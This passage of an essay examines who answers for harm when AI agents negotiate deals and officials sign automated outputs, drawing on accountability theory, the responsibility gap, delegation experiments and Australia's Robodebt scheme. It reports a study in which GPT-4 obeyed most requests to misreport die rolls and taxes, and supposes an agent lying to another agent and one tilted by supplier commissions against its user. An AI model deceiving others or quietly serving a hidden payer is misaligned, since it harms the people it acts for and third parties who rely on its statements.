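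A procedure deserves acceptance only if it gives people real opportunities to affect the result. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists the usual elements of a fair trial, including the right to be heard, impartial judges and timely notice. It adds that if a court relies on an AI system's output, the process behind that output must be transparent and open to challenge. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also discusses who sets a system's objectives, and argues that a transparent, user-friendly process can't make its results legitimate if one group does badly over a long period. For example, a friendlier hearing won't solve the problem if the software approves late work mainly in streets where people rarely complain.

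The city could check whether its hearings matter by rerunning past cases without residents' statements, just as it could rerun the builder's file without a suspect phrase. Many objections are weak, so most statements might reasonably make no difference. The city should therefore also add strong objections to some test files, such as a measurement showing that the drill is far too loud. If the recommendation still never changes, the hearings are a sham, even if residents are satisfied with them.

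## Who answers when an approved outcome turns out wrong?

Suppose Mara accepts the deal, the official signs the permit, and the drill's noise turns out to be far above the legal limit at the neighbour's bedroom window. The neighbour drives a bus and starts at five in the morning. By the sixth late night, his employer has twice sent him home as unfit to drive. Mara says her agent negotiated the hours, the company that supplied the agent says she approved them, and the official says her software found nothing wrong with the noise survey.

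In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum doesn't have to be the actor's principal; a court, for instance, can judge an official it never appointed. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, and Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums even though many can't impose penalties. But he doesn't count publishing information as accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

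The city fits this definition best, since the neighbour can take his complaint to the council, a court or a newspaper. The supplier answers mainly to Mara, who can complain and cancel her subscription but may be unable to make it open its logs. Mara owes nobody reasons for giving up her own quiet. The neighbour may still ask her for them, and if he then stopped speaking to her for years, that would be a consequence of sorts.

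An AI agent can answer as many questions as a forum asks, but it can't face consequences. The forum should therefore treat the agent's records as evidence and judge the people and companies behind the agent.

### The responsibility gap

It may be unfair to blame any of them. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes how it will behave. Someone who follows the manual can predict the results, and accepts responsibility for them by switching the machine on. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

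Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that learn while they work. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The building's managers couldn't have predicted this, and neither could the manufacturer, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Some errors were also unavoidable because the lift learned by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

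One reply is that a person can fill the gap by approving the result. An editor answers for an article someone else wrote because she chose to print it. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, assumes that such gaps exist and asks whether people can close them at will. In one sense they surely can. If Mara tells the neighbour she will answer for whatever the noise does to him, he has someone to claim from. But her promise doesn't mean she knew about the faulty survey, so it gives him little reason to resent her. It doesn't excuse the supplier either.

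Matthias considers having a human expert check a machine's cancer diagnoses and take responsibility for them, but he rules this out because the machine is meant for places where no expert is available. Mara can be reached by phone, but she isn't an expert on what builders pay for late nights.

*AI and Responsibility* argues that there is no gap, because many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes, and the difficulty is dealing with so many of them. This seems to describe the 23:00 finish better. The supplier could have compared the deal with Mara's limits before closing it, the builder commissioned the survey, and the official could have read it. Matthias's argument fits the price better, since perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agent would settle for 2,400 euros.

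Someone can pay for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of such accidents. A supplier can also have a duty to explain what its software did, even if the supplier could not have foreseen it.

### When is it fair to blame the person who approved?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that when an automated system fails, people may blame whoever was nearest to the machine. Elish argues that this person can protect the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

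Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on another instrument, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had given them misleading information and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

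She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who investigators found had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that rarely needed her to intervene.

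A permit office could use its official in the same way. If it gives her sixty drafts a day to sign, requiring her signature does little to catch errors, but it lets the office name her when something goes wrong.

Matthias says that a responsible person must know the particular facts and be free to choose among suitable alternatives. This suggests that someone who approves a finished result is responsible for it only if she knew the fact that made it wrong or could easily have found it, had the time and skill to see why it mattered, could have refused without undue hardship, and would have changed the outcome by refusing.

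If Mara's screen showed the 23:00 finish and she tapped "OK", she meets these conditions for her own lost sleep, but not for the faulty survey, which she never saw. The official had the survey in her file, and whether she deserves blame depends largely on why she didn't open it. She deserves blame if she skipped it to leave early, but if she was trying to meet a quota set by her manager, most of the blame belongs to him.

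These conditions could reward people for staying ignorant. Someone who switches off her agent's summaries to avoid reading them can truthfully say that she didn't know, but it is fair to blame her for choosing not to know.

### What people do when they can delegate

Experiments suggest that delegation helps people avoid blame and makes it easier for them to cheat. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and let one student in each group divide 20 points. That student could give everyone 5 points, keep 9 and give 9 to a second player while leaving the other two with 1 each, or let the second player choose. One of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

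When the first player chose the unfair split himself, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and the second player chose it, they took only 1.31 from him and 3.96 from the second player. Receivers were lenient with the first player, since he could have guaranteed a fair split by choosing it himself. First players seemed to expect this leniency, because 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish and only 17 per cent when they couldn't. Delegating also earned them the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split.

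In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die. When the die produced the unfair split, receivers took 2.98 points from him, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. So he escaped some blame, but much less than he did by delegating to a person. Mara's agent is somewhere between a person and a die. If her neighbour thinks of it as something that makes choices, she may escape most of his anger.

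Oexl (2013) found in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* that delegation shifts blame even onto someone who can't prevent an unfair result. Intermediaries who could choose only between two unfair outcomes still received more punishment than when the first player chose one directly. This supports Elish's worry about the official, because people may blame her for an outcome she had little power to change.

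Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed American participants ten die rolls on a screen and paid them a cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Honesty fell to about 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported for them, and to about 50 per cent when they chose which examples to train it on. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest.

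The last figure may exaggerate dishonesty, because it counts anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy as cheating. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead of these categories. People seem to find it easier to ask for profit than to write "if the die shows 1, report 6".

Other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. In the die task, they didn't clearly ask the AI to cheat more than the human, but the AI was far more likely to obey. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, while humans carried out 42 per cent. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. The models are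 old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a sentence, added after the user's instructions, that explicitly prohibited misreporting.

The builder could therefore cheat without quite deciding to. Suppose he sets his agent's dial to "lowest cost", and it falsely tells Mara's agent that the city has already approved the late work. He never asked for a lie, but he should answer for choosing a setting that encouraged one and not checking what the agent said. The supplier should answer for selling the dial. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance.

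### Whose side is the agent on?

Suppose the builder pays the company behind Mara's agent 100 euros for each deal his neighbours accept. Suppose also that, leaving aside the extra hour, 2,000 euros would exactly compensate her for the noise. She gains 400 euros if she accepts the offer of 2,400. If her agent holds out, there is an 80 per cent chance of 3,000 euros and a 20 per cent chance of no deal, so she gains 800 euros on average. She should hold out, but the company would then expect only 80 euros in commission instead of a certain 100, so it does better if she settles.

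Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, compare relying on an algorithm to taking a car to a mechanic. The customer can't tell whether a repair was necessary, and someone who could check everything might as well do the work herself. An algorithm has no interests of its own, but its designers may have built it to favour commercial interests over the user's.

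A legislature could require suppliers of AI agents to be loyal to the people the agents act for. American agency law already bars a human agent from taking a benefit from the other side without the principal's consent. Since a program can't owe duties, the law would have to place a similar duty on the supplier. The law professor Jack Balkin has proposed a comparable duty for online companies that hold people's data, modelled on the duties of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that the directors of these companies also owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the practices that harm users.

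Their objection is strong against a general duty to act in users' interests, because a supplier could claim to meet it while taking the commission. It is weaker against specific prohibitions, such as a ban on payments from the other side, or on a supplier running both agents in a bargain unless both users agree. Dowding and Taylor note that a company can let outside auditors inspect an algorithm in a way that nobody can inspect a human mind, although even experts may not understand a complex model. An auditor could still run the same negotiation with and without the commission and compare the results. Loyalty would not protect the neighbour, however, because a perfectly loyal agent might get Mara a better price by moving the noise closer to him.

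For now, who pays depends largely on contracts. Suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If Mara pays 10 euros a month on such terms, she could recover at most 120 euros, although the extra hours were worth 400 euros even at the price her agent accepted. Consumer law in some countries may override such a limit.

In its guide for companies, *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown expects customers to try to get around these limits. In its example, an agent that should buy ten chairs at 100 dollars each buys one chair a thousand times, turning a 1,000-dollar order into a 100,000-dollar one. The customer might argue that the supplier was grossly negligent, which could let the customer recover more than the limit. The firm also expects people outside the contract to sue the customer, which will then try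 to recover the money from the supplier. The customer will blame missing safeguards, and the supplier will blame the customer's instructions.

### Robodebt

The Australian government ran its Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 without having to justify the automated rule behind it. It was meant to identify people who had been overpaid welfare. Entitlements depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year, so the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported.

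Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the whole year, her earnings were 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden 13,000 dollars during her 13 fortnights on benefits. If she couldn't explain the difference, perhaps because she no longer had payslips from years earlier, the government used the average to calculate a debt.

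In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money and pay 112 million dollars in a settlement, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further 475 million.

Anyone could follow the arithmetic, so the government could explain how it had reached each figure. But it couldn't justify treating the figure as a debt, because an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money. There was no responsibility gap either. In 2023 the royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "crude and cruel" and reported that government lawyers had warned before it began that averaging didn't fit the law. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed the cabinet to be misled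 about whether the law needed to change. Morrison rejected that finding.

The people who received these demands could appeal to a welfare tribunal. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn from his ruling. The commission also found that officials had misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme. The government gave up averaging only in late 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

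The consequences for individuals came late. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had between them broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still in the service received reprimands, fines or demotions, but the commissioner had no power to punish those who had left.

### A forum for the neighbour

Mara and the builder can both ratify their deal, but they can't consent to it on the neighbour's behalf. A clause in their contract sending disputes to a private arbitrator wouldn't bind him either. The city can bind him through the permit, provided it gives him reasons that don't depend on the deal. He also needs a body he can appeal to if those reasons turn out to be false.

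A hearing before the permit was issued wouldn't be enough. Bovens separates consultation, which feeds into a decision, from accountability, which comes after it. The neighbour could have said at the hearing that he starts work at five, but he couldn't have reported how loud the drill was at his window.

He could sue the builder, but a lawyer would probably cost more than the 400 euros that ten hours of lost quiet are worth at the price Mara's agent accepted. He would do better with an adjudicator from outside the permit office who charges little and can rule within a day or two. The city would have to tell him that the permit exists and how to complain. The adjudicator would need the power to demand the agents' messages, the noise survey and a record of what the official read, and to question the builder, the supplier and the city.

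On the morning after the sixth night, the adjudicator could still stop the last four nights of work, order new measurements and make the builder pay for the nights already lost. If the same fault in the city's software had let other bad surveys through, she should also be able to make the office fix the fault and reopen those permits. Otherwise each neighbour would have to win a separate case, as people did at Carney's tribunal while the scheme continued.
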